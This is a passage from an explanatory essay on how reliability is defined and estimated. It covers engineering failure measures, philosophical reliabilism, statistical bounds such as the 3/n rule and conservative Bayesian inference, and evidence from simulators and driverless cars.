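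| Probability of failure on demand | Chance of failing on a randomly chosen occasion when the system has to act | The emergency shutdown system of a nuclear reactor |
| Mission survival | Chance of completing a whole mission without a failure | A job with a natural length, such as a flight |
| Availability | Share of the time that the system is working | A telephone exchange or an airline's booking system |

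The wrong measure can make a system look much better than it is. Littlewood and Strigini (2000), in *Software Reliability and Dependability*, report that some reactor protection systems may fail on no more than one demand in 10,000. If the reactor needs an emergency shutdown once a year, that is one failure in about 88 million hours. The hourly figure sounds far more impressive, but it mostly counts hours when no shutdown was needed.

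Critical systems on airliners must usually have less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying about 3,300 hours a year for 30 years, flies about 100 million hours. At that rate, the chance of at least one such failure over the life of the fleet is about 10 percent. Littlewood and Strigini consider this requirement reasonable because each aircraft has many critical systems. They add that flight-control failures are most likely at take-off and landing, so a rate per flight may be more useful than a rate per hour. Ten one-hour flights involve ten times as many landings as one ten-hour flight.

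If a system fails at a constant rate of r times per hour, its chance of surviving a mission of t hours is e^(−rt). A space probe that fails on average once in 10,000 hours has a 99 percent chance of completing a 100-hour mission, but only a 42 percent chance of lasting a year.

Availability doesn't show how failures are spread out. A system that works 99.9 percent of the time could break down once a year for almost nine hours, or 526 times for a minute each. A shop might prefer the short breakdowns. Littlewood and Strigini think that in air traffic control, frequent short breakdowns are probably more dangerous than rare long ones.

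A program does not wear out, and if it fails on a particular input, it will fail on that input every time until someone corrects the fault. People still can't be certain when it will fail, because they don't know which inputs will come next or which untried inputs will cause a failure. Littlewood and Strigini argue that only probabilities can express this uncertainty.

### One program, two users

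Because failures depend on the inputs, a program can be reliable for one user and unreliable for another. Suppose program P fails on 0.1 percent of invoices and 2 percent of tax returns, while program Q fails on 0.5 percent of both. A shop uses its program for invoices 95 percent of the time. An accountant uses one for tax returns 80 percent of the time. Each user's failure rate is the average of the two rates, weighted by how often they do each task:

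| | Program P | Program Q |
|---|---|---|
| Shop | 0.2% | 0.5% |
| Accountant | 1.6% | 0.5% |

The shop should buy P and the accountant should buy Q. Neither program is simply the more reliable one.

This calculation assumes that both users' invoices are equally difficult, which may be false. The accountant's clients might trade in foreign currencies, for instance. In 1993 Littlewood and Strigini knew of no way to predict a program's reliability in one environment from tests in another, because nobody could measure how much harder one environment was than the other. Reliability also depends on the other software on the computer, since programs can interfere with one another.

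### Low failure rates, repeatability and trust

The word "reliable" has at least three meanings in ordinary speech. It can mean that something rarely fails (the engineers' sense), that it gives the same outcome when a task is repeated (repeatability), or that people have good reason to trust it. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) defines reliability as a system's ability to "consistently perform its intended function", which combines the first two meanings.

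Reliability, in the sense of giving the same result each time, does not guarantee that the result is right. A kitchen scale that always reads 100 grams too high is repeatable but always wrong. Its repeatability is still useful, because a cook who knows about the error can subtract 100 grams. Good results can also vary, as when a writer asked for a short poem on ten occasions produces ten different poems, all of them good. Researchers therefore score the repeatability of AI agents separately from their success.

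Trust involves more than a low failure rate. Suppose a bookkeeper makes one mistake in 10,000 entries but would steal if the audits stopped. The bookkeeper is extremely reliable under the stated conditions, which include the audits, but an employer who knew about the willingness to steal would not trust them. Trustworthiness depends partly on how an agent would behave in conditions that nobody has tested. Engineers also use the broader term dependability, which covers safety, security and availability as well as reliability.

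### Lewis Carroll's two clocks

Counting correct answers can also rank a less reliable source above a more reliable one. In *The Two Clocks*, Carroll asks whether it is better to have a clock that is right once a year or one that is right twice a day. The reader chooses the second, and Carroll then explains that it has stopped, while the first loses a minute a day. The slow clock takes 720 days to fall twelve hours behind and be right again. In that time the stopped clock is right 1,440 times. The puzzle dates from a family magazine of about 1850, according to *A clock that stands still is sure to point right*, a post on a mailing list about the history of sayings.

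If a slow clock is judged by how often it shows exactly the right time, reducing the time it loses each day makes it score worse. Cut the Knot's *Clock never showing right time might be preferable* retells a story about a professor who asked a computer to choose between a stopped watch and one that lost a second a day. The computer recommended the stopped watch because the slow one would be right only once in 120 years.

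Even if being nearly right is good enough, the losing clock does no better than the stopped clock over the full 720 days. The stopped clock is within five minutes of the right time for ten minutes twice a day, which is 1.4 percent of the time. The losing clock is within five minutes for the first five days and the last five, which is also 1.4 percent. Both clocks are wrong by three hours on average.

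The clock that loses a minute a day is better than the stopped clock because its owner can correct its errors. If the owner resets it every Sunday, it is never more than seven minutes slow, whereas resetting the stopped clock helps only for a moment. The owner of the slow clock can also work out the right time from the date of the last reset. The owner of the stopped clock would need another clock to know when it was right.

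Stepney (2012), in *stopped clock is never right*, treats a clock as a simple computer whose output someone has to interpret. On this view, a stopped clock is never right, but a clock that is exactly an hour slow is always right because its user can add an hour. This stretches the word "right", but it is a useful reminder that a reliability figure describes a device together with how people set, read and correct it.

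### Goldman on justified belief

Bertrand Russell described a man who looks at a stopped clock just when it happens to be right. He forms a true belief about the time, but most philosophers would deny that he knows the time. Goldman (1979), in *What Is Justified Belief?*, proposed a theory that helps describe such cases. The theory, called process reliabilism, holds that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it, meaning one that tends to produce true beliefs rather than false ones.

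Goldman began with examples of how people form beliefs. Wishful thinking, guesswork and hasty generalisation produce beliefs that are unjustified and often wrong, while normal eyesight, memory and good reasoning produce beliefs that are justified and usually right. Justification also comes in degrees. Someone who sees a mountain goat clearly from 30 yards has a better justified belief than someone who glimpses it from far away, and people make more mistakes when they judge from distant glimpses.

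Reasoning needs a separate rule, because even perfect reasoning can give false results from false premises. A shopper who adds up a bill correctly will still get the wrong total if one of the prices is wrong. Goldman therefore requires only that reasoning be *conditionally reliable*, meaning that it usually leads to true conclusions when it starts from true beliefs. The starting beliefs must also be justified, so whether a belief is justified depends on its whole history and not just the last step.

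The theory does not require a process to be perfect, so it allows justified false beliefs, such as a farmer's belief in the forecast on the five days in 100 when the meteorologist is wrong. The theory also allows unjustified true beliefs. Someone who believes the coin-tosser on one of those days may be right, but only by luck. In Goldman's own example, Nelson comes to believe a difficult mathematical truth through hopelessly confused reasoning.

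A justified belief can still be true by luck. Russell's man looked at a clock, which is normally a good way to tell the time. Goldman accepted that a justified true belief can fall short of knowledge. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he had tried in 1967 to exclude lucky cases by requiring that a belief have an appropriate cause.

Unlike an engineer, Goldman did not require evidence that the process is reliable. A woman who has forgotten where she learned a fact may still be justified in believing it, even if she can no longer defend it. He also imagined a kindly demon who arranges the world so that wishful thinking usually comes true. Wishful thinking would then be reliable, and the theory seems to imply that the beliefs it produces would be justified. Goldman considered accepting this, counting only success in natural surroundings, or judging every process by how well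 it works in the actual world, but he was unsure which reply was best.

### Which process, and which error rate?

Russell's clock also raises a harder problem for the theory. The process that produced the man's belief is reliable if described as looking at a clock, but unreliable if described as looking at a stopped clock. Goldman had noticed that people can describe the process behind any belief broadly or narrowly, and that the error rate depends on the description. If the description is so narrow that it fits only one case, the process is either completely reliable or completely unreliable.

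Conee and Feldman made this a major objection in *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism* (1998). In their example, a woman looks out of a window on a sunny afternoon and sees a maple tree. The process that formed her belief can be described as eyesight, which is fairly reliable, or as judging a tree's species from the shape of its leaves, which may be more reliable. It can also be described as identifying a tree behind a solid obstruction, in this case a window pane, which is usually very unreliable. Conee and Feldman argue that until reliabilists identify the relevant type of process, reliabilism has no implications about whether her belief is justified.

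Conee and Feldman set three conditions for a solution. It must follow a general principle, give plausible verdicts, and rely on reliability without bringing in some other idea of good evidence. Choosing a description to suit each case fails the first condition, like explaining the result of every horse race by saying that the winner was "the suitable type" of horse. Everyday categories such as "a quick glance" are too broad, because a quick glance is enough to see that there is a tree but not to count its leaves. Scientific categories don't identify a single process either, since one act of seeing is at once an electrochemical, a perceptual and a visual process. Conee and Feldman concluded that the prospects for a solution were "worse than bleak".

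Statisticians know a similar difficulty as the reference class problem. Suppose a hospital has checked 1,000 of a radiologist's X-ray readings. A child has an X-ray at night, the radiologist finds no fracture, and the parents ask how likely the reading is to be wrong. The hospital's records contain several possible answers:

| Class of readings | Readings | Errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
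| All readings | 1,000 | 40 | 4% |
| Night readings | 200 | 20 | 10% |
| Children's X-rays | 100 | 2 | 2% |
| Children's X-rays at night | 3 | 0 | 0% |

The reading belongs to all four classes. The last is the most specific, but three readings give almost no information about its error rate. Even if the true error rate were 10 percent, all three readings would be correct 73 percent of the time.

The philosopher Hans Reichenbach recommended using the narrowest class for which good statistics exist. This rule does not help here because night readings and children's X-rays both have reasonable statistics and neither class contains the other. *A Formal Solution to Reichenbach's Reference Class Problem* (Thorn, 2019) proposes a formal method for such conflicts. Statisticians would often use partial pooling, as the bus company could for its routes, and estimate the error rate for children's X-rays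 read at night from those three readings and all the others. The hospital would still have to decide which features to record. If radiologists make more mistakes at the end of a long shift, pooling cannot account for this unless the hospital has recorded shift lengths.

Hájek argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that the problem affects most accounts of probability, not only those that define it as a frequency. He suggests that part of it disappears if people treat every probability as relative to some condition. On this view, the radiologist has a 4 percent error rate for readings in general and a 10 percent rate for night readings, and neither is the one real rate. The engineers' phrase "under stated conditions" has the same effect. Hájek concedes that people still have to decide which figure to act on.

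Reliabilists have given a similar reply to Conee and Feldman. Michael Bishop argued that the generality problem arises for every plausible theory of justification, because anyone who defends a belief by citing the reliability of their method must explain why that description of the method matters more than the others. Conee's *The specificity of the generality problem* (2013) answered that the problem is specific to process reliabilism. Even if Bishop is right, his argument does not solve the problem for reliabilism.

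Juan Comesaña's solution was to define the relevant process as believing a particular thing on the basis of particular evidence. *Is there a well-founded solution to the generality problem?* explains that all theories need an account of what it is to base a belief on evidence, so reliabilists could borrow it. This works fairly well for the maple tree, but badly for mathematics. Believing a mathematical truth on the basis of tea leaves would never lead to a false belief, because that truth could not have been false. Nelson's confused reasoning would then count as perfectly reliable.

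The problem is more serious for a theory of justification than for engineering, because the theory needs one correct description of each process. Engineers can choose a description to suit a decision, as long as they state it before they look at the results. The parents should care about the features that affect the error rate and that someone could have known at the time of the reading. A hospital deciding whether to employ a second radiologist at night needs only the 10 percent figure and the consequences of the errors.

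### Computational reliabilism

Scientists often rely on computer simulations with far more steps than any person could check. In *Grounds for trust*, Durán and Formanek (2018) ask how anyone can be justified in believing the results. They start from the philosopher Paul Humphreys's idea that a process is epistemically opaque to people who do not know all the steps that matter to its result. If people had to inspect every step to be justified, nobody could be justified in believing the results of most simulations. They argue that people can be justified if the simulation is reliable, meaning that its results are trustworthy most of the time. They call this view computational reliabilism.

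They list four sources of evidence for reliability:

- *Verification and validation.* Verification checks that the program correctly solves the equations of its model, and validation checks that the model represents the world well enough for its intended use. These are the two relationships in Smith's diagram.
- *Robustness analysis.* Researchers check whether different models give the same result. For example, one group compared two simulations of an epidemic in Italy, one that represented individual people and one that represented groups of travellers. The two shared the same starting conditions, so they could also have shared a mistake, which is the weakness of Levins's "independent lies".
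- *A history of successes and failures.* Programmers keep methods that have worked and drop those that have not.
- *Expert knowledge.* Durán and Formanek consider this a rather weak source when it stands alone, because experts can be idiosyncratic. They consider verification and validation stronger, because these methods depend on mathematics.

Goldman does not require believers to have a reason to think that a process is reliable, but Durán and Formanek expect researchers to give reasons for trusting their checks. The checks might be unreliable, and so might the checks on those. Durán and Formanek admit that they cannot say where this chain ends.

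Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, extends the theory to machine learning. He looks at evidence from outside the system to justify its output, whereas many researchers try to reveal how the system produced it. This evidence falls into three groups: technical performance, fit with scientific knowledge, and acceptance by scientists and others after testing and debate. His examples of bad signs include the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients overdoses. Its makers had not tested the software properly, its error messages were cryptic, and it had no backup safety mechanism.

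Durán argues that accuracy alone is not enough to justify accepting a model's output. In 2016, Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a neural network on about 1,850 identity photographs. About 1,120 showed people without criminal convictions, and the rest showed people who had been convicted or were wanted by the police. The network scored 0.954 on a standard measure of how well it separated the two groups. This means that, given one random photograph from each group, it would assign the higher "criminal" score to the one from the convicted or wanted group about 95 percent of the time. Durán reads the score more loosely, as meaning that the network was right about 95 percent of the time. When Wu and Zhang shuffled the labels and retrained the network, its accuracy fell to 48 percent, so the original result reflected some real difference between the groups. Durán still denies that anyone could be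 justified in calling a person a criminal on this basis, because criminality depends on laws and social conditions, not facial features.

His verdict is right, but ordinary error rates lead to the same verdict once we specify how the network will be used. Suppose it flags 90 percent of the people in the criminal group and wrongly flags 10 percent of the others. In the study, about 85 percent of the people it flagged would belong to the criminal group. In a town where one person in 100 has a conviction, only about 8 percent of those it flagged would have one. The case shows that a test score is not the same as reliability in use, but it is weaker evidence that reliability itself involves more than a low failure rate.

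Durán also points out that a system can be reliable in one place but not another. IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments, did well in the United States, but in South Korea and Denmark only a fraction of its recommendations matched those of local doctors, though a mismatch does not show which of them was wrong. Reliability can also change over time. Ratti and Zuchowski (2026), in *What Can Artificial Intelligence Learn from Medicine?*, discuss a system that learns to recognise COVID-19 from symptoms such as loss of smell. As the virus mutates, fewer patients have those symptoms, and the system gets worse although nobody has altered it. They suggest that developers learn from how researchers test new drugs. Doctors often don't know how a drug works, but trials can still establish that it works.

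Durán does not explain how to weigh his indicators against one another when they conflict, and says that no complete answer is available yet. His definition also requires an algorithm to be right only "most of the time", which is far too low a standard for a drug dispenser. Finally, the indicators are only evidence of reliability, since a carelessly written program might happen to work perfectly and one built by an exemplary team of experts might fail.

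*A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) raises a practical objection to computational reliabilism. If a doctor and a computer recommend different treatments, the view seems to imply that the doctor should follow the more reliable one's recommendation, but often nobody knows which one that is. The reference class problem makes this harder to determine, because the computer could be better on average and the doctor better for patients like this one. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) proposes evaluating the doctor and the computer as a team, and treats evidence that they complement each other as one more indicator of reliability. This is useful for judging the team's record, but not for deciding which treatment to give when the two disagree.

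### Following orders and using judgement

Smith thought that a person's reliability depended on more than a good record. The soldier in his example has to interpret orders that cannot cover every situation, and Smith noted that society treats blind obedience as a moral failing, not just a weakness. When "model and world part company", people rely on one another's judgement and sense of responsibility.

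This creates a dilemma for designers, because people can correct a machine's mistakes only if it lets them intervene, and then they can make mistakes of their own. Smith's example is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where the design left much to the operators and they responded wrongly. Human judgement also has an error rate. Suppose a warning system is wrong in 10 cases out of 1,000, and an officer catches eight of those errors. Total errors fall to seven if the officer also rejects five correct warnings, but rise to 22 if the officer rejects 20.

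Smith expected some people to suggest building responsibility into computers. He did not think this impossible in principle, but he pointed out that people can act responsibly without knowing what responsibility is, so they may be unable to write it down for a machine. In 1985, he thought artificial intelligence was as far from human levels of responsibility "as mosquitos are from flying to the moon". He also warned that even a responsible machine would sometimes do the wrong thing, as responsible people do, because it would still have to use models that leave things out. For the same reason, he was as uneasy about a person having to make a nuclear decision in seconds as about a computer doing so.

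Smith's 2019 book, *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence*, distinguishes reckoning from judgement. Reckoning is calculation with representations, which computers do extremely well. Judgement is careful thought that suits the actual situation and rests on ethical commitment. Following the philosopher John Haugeland, Smith held that an agent capable of judgement must care whether its representations are true of the world. He thought the machine-learning systems of the time only reckoned, and feared that people would give them work that needs judgement.

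One difficulty with this distinction is that caring about the truth does not guarantee finding it. A devoted doctor may misdiagnose more patients than an indifferent machine, and a patient choosing between them would have good reason to compare their error rates. Smith could reply that error rates come from past cases, and that judgement matters most in cases unlike them. That is a good reason to value judgement, but it also means records of ordinary cases cannot show whether a person or a machine has enough of it. Evaluators would have to create unusual situations and observe what each does.

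For situations that instructions do not cover, Pan and colleagues recommend giving an AI agent written procedures like those for a junior operator, including rules about when to stop and ask for help, and enforcing its limits with separate controls that it cannot switch off. They count it as a success when the agent recognises that its reasoning is incomplete and hands the case to a person. This requires less of a machine than Smith's judgement does, since the agent only has to notice that it may be wrong. But an agent whose model leaves out the moon may not notice this, and so may not ask for help.

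## How an error rate is estimated from trials

Evaluators can estimate how often an agent fails without knowing what its model leaves out. If NORAD had counted Thule's false alarms for a year, it could have estimated their rate even if nobody had considered the moon as a cause. Evaluators test a system many times under real conditions, count the failures, and calculate how much chance could have affected the count. This works well for error rates of about one in a thousand, but nobody can run enough trials to estimate the much lower rates required for airliners.

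### The procedure

Suppose a hospital wants to know the error rate of a machine like Smith's drug dispenser. It has to take five steps.

1. *Define failure.* The hospital might count any dose that is more than 10 percent too large or too small. It also needs a way to recognise failures. If the checkers notice only half of them, the estimate will be about half the true rate.
2. *Choose the unit of exposure,* such as doses, patients or days. Pan and colleagues point out that reports of AI failures often lack this figure, and that a count without it is not a rate. The trials should also be independent. Checking 2,000 doses for one patient would reveal little about the machine's errors with other patients.
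3. *Sample from real operating conditions.* If the hospital picks doses at random from every ward, day and night, common and rare cases will appear in roughly their true proportions. Testers who pick the cases themselves may choose easy ones.
4. *Count.* Suppose the checkers find 6 failures in 2,000 doses, a rate of 0.3 percent.
5. *State the uncertainty.* Another 2,000 doses might produce 3 failures or 10. The usual statement is a 95 percent confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that captures the true rate at least 95 percent of the time. Here it runs from about 0.11 to 0.65 percent.

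### The 3/n rule

If the checkers find no failures, the estimated rate is zero, but the true rate may be higher. Suppose the machine fails with probability p on each trial. The chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−pn) when p is small. Since e^(−3) is about 0.05, a machine with a failure probability of 3/n would have only about a 5 percent chance of completing n trials without a failure. If the hospital sees no failures in n trials, it can say with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below about 3/n. To show at that confidence level that the machine fails less than once in 1,000 doses, the hospital needs about 3,000 trials without a failure. For 99 percent confidence, the limit rises to about 4.6/n.

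A failure during the test doesn't make the goal unreachable, but it raises the number of trials needed:

| Failures seen | Upper limit on the rate, 95% confidence | Trials needed to show less than 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 3,000 |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 4,700 |
| 2 | 6.3/n | 6,300 |
| 5 | 10.5/n | 10,500 |

Testers have to count every trial, including the failures. A machine that fails on average once in 1,000 doses has about a 5 percent chance of delivering 3,000 doses without a failure. If its makers run batches of 3,000 until one has no failures and report only that batch, they will probably have one to report within 14 batches.

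Repairing the machine after a failure also restarts the count. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022) compares two programs that each run for 10,000 hours. One never fails, while the other fails ten times and has each fault corrected. Neither has any known faults at the end, but the second will probably show new ones in the next 10,000 hours.

### Littlewood and Strigini's result

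The 3/n rule gives an upper bound on the failure rate, but after t₀ hours of testing without a failure, a system's owner may want to know how likely the system is to survive another t hours. Littlewood and Strigini answered this question with Bayesian statistics, in which an assessor starts with prior probabilities and revises them as evidence arrives.

1. Assume that the system fails at a constant but unknown rate of r times per hour. An assessor with no prior knowledge treats every value of r as equally plausible.
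2. If the rate is r, the chance of t₀ hours without failure is e^(−rt₀). By Bayes's theorem, the plausibility of each rate after the test is proportional to this chance. For the probabilities to add up to 1, their density must be t₀e^(−rt₀).
3. If the rate is r, the chance of surviving t more hours is e^(−rt).
4. Averaging this chance over all possible rates gives

∫ e^(−rt) t₀e^(−rt₀) dr = t₀/(t₀ + t).

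After 1,000 clean hours, the system therefore has a 99 percent chance of surviving another 10 hours, a 50 percent chance of surviving another 1,000, and a 10 percent chance of surviving another 9,000. The chance is always one half when the further time t equals the clean time t₀. An assessor who wants a median time to failure of 10⁹ hours therefore needs 10⁹ hours of clean testing, or about 114,000 years. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft flies about a tenth of those hours in 30 years.

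Littlewood and Strigini admit that this prior is unrealistic, since few engineers would find a thousand failures an hour as plausible as one a year. But a more favourable prior helps only if it is already very favourable. In one of their examples, an assessor wants to conclude from only 1,000 hours of testing that the median time to failure is a million hours. Before any testing, a prior that leads to this conclusion already gives the system a 46 percent chance of surviving a million hours. The test raises that chance only to 50 percent, so the assessor has to believe almost the whole conclusion in advance.

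### Why debugging brings diminishing returns

Developers usually correct faults as they find them, so a program should become more reliable during testing. Statisticians use *reliability growth models* to estimate its current reliability from the lengthening gaps between failures. Littlewood and Strigini applied one to test data from a military-style command and control system. These are some of their results, in units of running time:

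| Failures so far | Total test time | Estimated mean time to next failure |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 6,380 | 289 |
| 80 | 20,567 | 490 |
| 100 | 42,015 | 776 |
| 130 | 74,364 | 1,054 |

The mean time to failure rose less than fourfold while the total test time rose almost twelvefold, because some faults cause failures much more often than others and testers tend to find those first. The remaining faults take longer to find, and removing each one improves reliability less. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

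Most of these models also assume that every repair works, but a repair can introduce a new fault, and there is no limit to how much worse than the original it could be. Programmers can gain confidence in a repair only by running the program for a long time afterwards, so they have the least evidence that the last repair before release worked.

Two NASA engineers, Butler and Finelli, reached similar conclusions in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). They considered a system that must have no more than a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Its mean time to failure would have to be about 10¹⁰ hours. On average, engineers would wait over a million years to see one failure if they tested a single copy, and 114 years if they tested 10,000 copies.

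Butler and Finelli then asked whether reliability growth could shorten the wait. In an earlier experiment, correcting a program's first few faults had reduced its failure probability from 0.98 per input to less than 0.001. If each further correction kept reducing it by the same factor, as they assumed, programmers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the target. With the program handling ten inputs a second, finding the last of the 23 would take about 340,000 years.

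Systems that rarely have to act are an exception. If a system receives one input a month and engineers can test it on ten inputs a second, testing for the same target would take only about 16 days. Butler and Finelli thought few real-time systems would qualify, because slower systems usually take longer over each input and someone also has to check the answers. But an emergency shutdown system with a modest target can qualify. A reactor might need it once a year, but engineers can test it on 3,000 simulated emergencies in a few weeks.

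### What changed in twenty years

Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, revisited their argument and found that it still held. Faster computers had made very long tests practical, because engineers could run a program on an emulator, software that imitates the intended hardware. But after ten million trials without an observed failure, the main worry is whether the test equipment works and whether the automatic checker would have detected a failure, rather than bad luck.

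Requirements had meanwhile become stricter. The protection system at Britain's Sizewell B nuclear station was allowed to fail on no more than one demand in ten million. For a newer design proposed for Britain, the limit was one in a billion.

They also corrected other authors who had cited them as proving that nobody could ever support a claim better than one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands. They had set no such limit, because what testers can show depends on the system and on how much they can test it. If they rewrote the paper, they would put more emphasis on an assessor's confidence in a claim, and would distinguish evidence of a low failure rate from evidence that a system has no dangerous faults at all. Careful design and proof provide the second kind of evidence, and raise what later authors call the probability of perfection.

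### What prior evidence can add

Assessors usually know something about a system before they test it. They may know that its developers have succeeded before, but a short record supports only a modest claim. If an assessor starts with no opinion about a development method and sees it succeed on all n projects, the probability that it will succeed on the next is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes this is 11/12, which leaves a 1 in 12 chance that the next system will miss its target. The calculation assumes that the new project resembles the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini knew of no way to measure the similarity.

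A more basic difficulty is that a full Bayesian calculation needs a probability for every possible failure rate, and experts find it hard to state even one or two. In *conservative Bayesian inference*, assessors use only what an expert is willing to state and assume the worst about everything else. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (2011), start with an expert who has a doubt of x that the probability of failure on demand is below y. The worst case consistent with this is a probability 1 − x that the system fails at exactly the rate y, and a probability x that it fails every time. The chance of failure on the next demand is then at most

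(1 − x)y + x = x + y − xy.

Suppose an expert is 99 percent sure that a system fails less than once in 100,000 demands. With x = 0.01 and y = 0.00001, the formula gives a limit of about one failure in 100 demands, and nearly all of it comes from the expert's 1 percent doubt. The expert's confidence therefore doesn't justify treating a much weaker claim, such as one failure in 1,000, as certain, though engineers sometimes reason that it does. To support that weaker claim, the doubt must be below 0.001.

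This conservatism is severe because it allows for a system that fails every time, and even a few successful trials rule that out. After n clean trials, the most damaging possibility is a system that fails about once in n demands, since a worse one would probably have failed already and a better one does less harm. Revising the expert's probabilities for this worst case gives the following limits:

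| Clean trials | Limit on the chance of failure on the next demand |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 100 |
| 10 | about 1 in 2,800 |
| 100 | about 1 in 21,000 |
| 1,000 | about 1 in 73,000 |

By the 3/n rule, 1,000 clean trials alone would only support an error rate below about one in 330. Prior evidence can therefore add a great deal when a short test backs it up. But the gain depends entirely on whether the expert was justified in being 99 percent sure at the start, and the table would look just as impressive if the expert were overconfident.

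The Sizewell B nuclear reactor shows how hard it is to agree on such a figure. Its software-based main protection system was supposed to fail on no more than one demand in 10,000. As Bishop and colleagues recount, nuclear experts could not agree that the evidence supported this. Reviewers then found that one in 1,000 would be enough, partly because they could make a stronger claim for the simpler backup system. The regulators accepted this less strict limit based on the design process and analysis of the program. Extensive tests supported it with high confidence only after the reactor had its licence. Nobody had stated how confident the regulators were, or needed to be, when they approved it.

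### Do programs fail at random?

Some engineers think that nobody should use these methods on software, because programs do not wear out and break unpredictably as metal parts do. Daniels and Tudor argue that the statistics require the same chance of success on every run, and that most programs violate this. They give several examples:

- A program counts its own runs with a counter that can go no higher than 65,535. It works perfectly 65,535 times and then fails when the counter returns to zero.
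- A program cannot handle 29 February. If its owners start it on 1 March 2016, they will see 35,040 hours of perfect operation before it fails on 29 February 2020.
- A million copies of a program each run for an hour without failing. This adds up to a million hours, but doesn't show that any copy will run for two.

Symons and Horner add that running a program for a long time covers only a tiny fraction of its possible paths, and that one cannot always be sure its errors follow a probability distribution.

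Littlewood and Strigini, Butler and Finelli, and Bishop and colleagues all answer that the uncertainty lies in the inputs. Testers can strengthen this answer by supplying the randomness themselves. If they draw 3,000 cases at random from those the program will receive in use, the 3/n rule follows from the random draw, however the faults are arranged and however many paths the program has. Opinion polls work for the same reason, because pollsters select voters at random even though voters do not choose their parties that way.

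The examples still show how easily testers can draw from the wrong set. Four years without a leap day are not a random sample of dates. If testers had set the program's clock to random dates, about one in 1,461 would have been 29 February, and they would have had about an 87 percent chance of meeting the fault within 3,000 trials. For the counter, they could start each trial from a random point in the program's working life. For a system that has to run for a month, each trial should last a month. But testers can take these precautions only if they realise that the date, the counter or the length of the run matters, so the precautions also depend on a model that may leave something out.

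Engineering standards reflect the disagreement. The general industrial standard IEC 61508 accepts statistical testing and gives numbers of trials that match the 3/n rule. The aviation standard DO-178C requires developers to follow and document specified practices, and does not attach a failure rate to the result. Littlewood and Strigini judged this approach inadequate when it appeared in an earlier version of the standard. Daniels and Tudor defend it on its record, writing that in nearly 30 years no airliner has been destroyed in passenger service because software developed to the standard failed to meet its requirements.

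That defence relies on the kind of evidence they distrust, a count of failures over a period of exposure. It also depends heavily on the definition of failure. Daniels and Tudor report that in the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, the software met its requirements, and those requirements made it push the nose down when a sensor failed. The crashes therefore do not count as failures in the record, though they would matter to anyone deciding whether to board the aircraft.

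The methods seem to suit some systems better than others. Daniels and Tudor accept them for a simple safety interlock that keeps no memory of earlier inputs. Ashmore (2014) likewise argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that software reliability can be measured in at least one important kind of case, but probably not in all. He adds that where measurement is possible, developers who only follow a standard may miss chances to reduce risk.

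### Testing against a simulator

Many tests of dangerous systems have to be run in simulators, which Smith distrusted because they are built on models too. The usual reply is that engineers can validate the simulator against real events. Littlewood and Strigini mention industrial projects in which later use confirmed the reliability that developers had predicted from tests.

Both points can be put into one calculation. Littlewood and Strigini suggest estimating how often an assumption fails, and cautiously supposing that the system fails whenever it does. Suppose a simulator misrepresents the real situation on one occasion in 10,000. Then

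real failure rate ≤ failure rate in the simulator + 1/10,000.

Ten million simulated trials without a failure put the failure rate in simulation below one in three million. The bound on the real failure rate stays at about one in 10,000, because the simulator itself may be wrong that often. Engineers can lower this bound only by improving the simulator, not by running more simulated trials. By the 3/n rule, they need about 30,000 comparisons with reality, all without an error, to show that the simulator is wrong less than once in 10,000 occasions.

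Validation is still worthwhile, because engineers can make these comparisons safely. They can use any ordinary journey to test whether a driving simulator predicts how other cars move. But they learn little about emergencies this way, and for events that have never happened, such as the nuclear attack that worried Smith, they have no real outcome to compare with the simulation.

Reconstructing past accidents is a partial solution. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in American cities, simulated how its software would have acted in real fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82 percent when it replaced the other driver. This is good evidence about human mistakes, but it cannot reveal new kinds of crash that only a machine would cause, because those are not in the records.

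### How many miles a driverless car needs

Driverless cars are a good test of all these methods because they have now driven far enough on public roads to produce real error rates. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated how many miles driverless cars would have to drive to show that they were safe. American drivers were then involved in about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the 3/n rule, a driverless fleet would need to drive 3/0.0000000109, or about 275 million, miles without a death to show with 95 percent confidence that its death rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take twelve and a half years. Measuring the fleet's death rate to within 20 percent would take about 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same cars.

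Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, almost exactly the first of these distances. That would be enough only if none of the miles had involved a death, and it is far too little to measure the rate. Waymo does not publish a separate comparison for deaths, because it considers the mileage too small. Less severe crashes are much more common, so they need far fewer miles. Its figures for these, compared with human drivers in the same areas, are:

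| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |

Waymo's most striking figure, a 95 percent reduction in crashes with serious injuries or deaths, is based on the fewest events. Its cars had about 3 such crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58. By chance, a true average anywhere from 0.6 to 8.8 could produce a count of 3, so the real reduction could be anywhere from 85 to 99 percent. Waymo also leaves a crash out of this category until it has the police report. If two more crashes were added, the reduction would fall to 91 percent.

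### Making the comparison with human drivers fair

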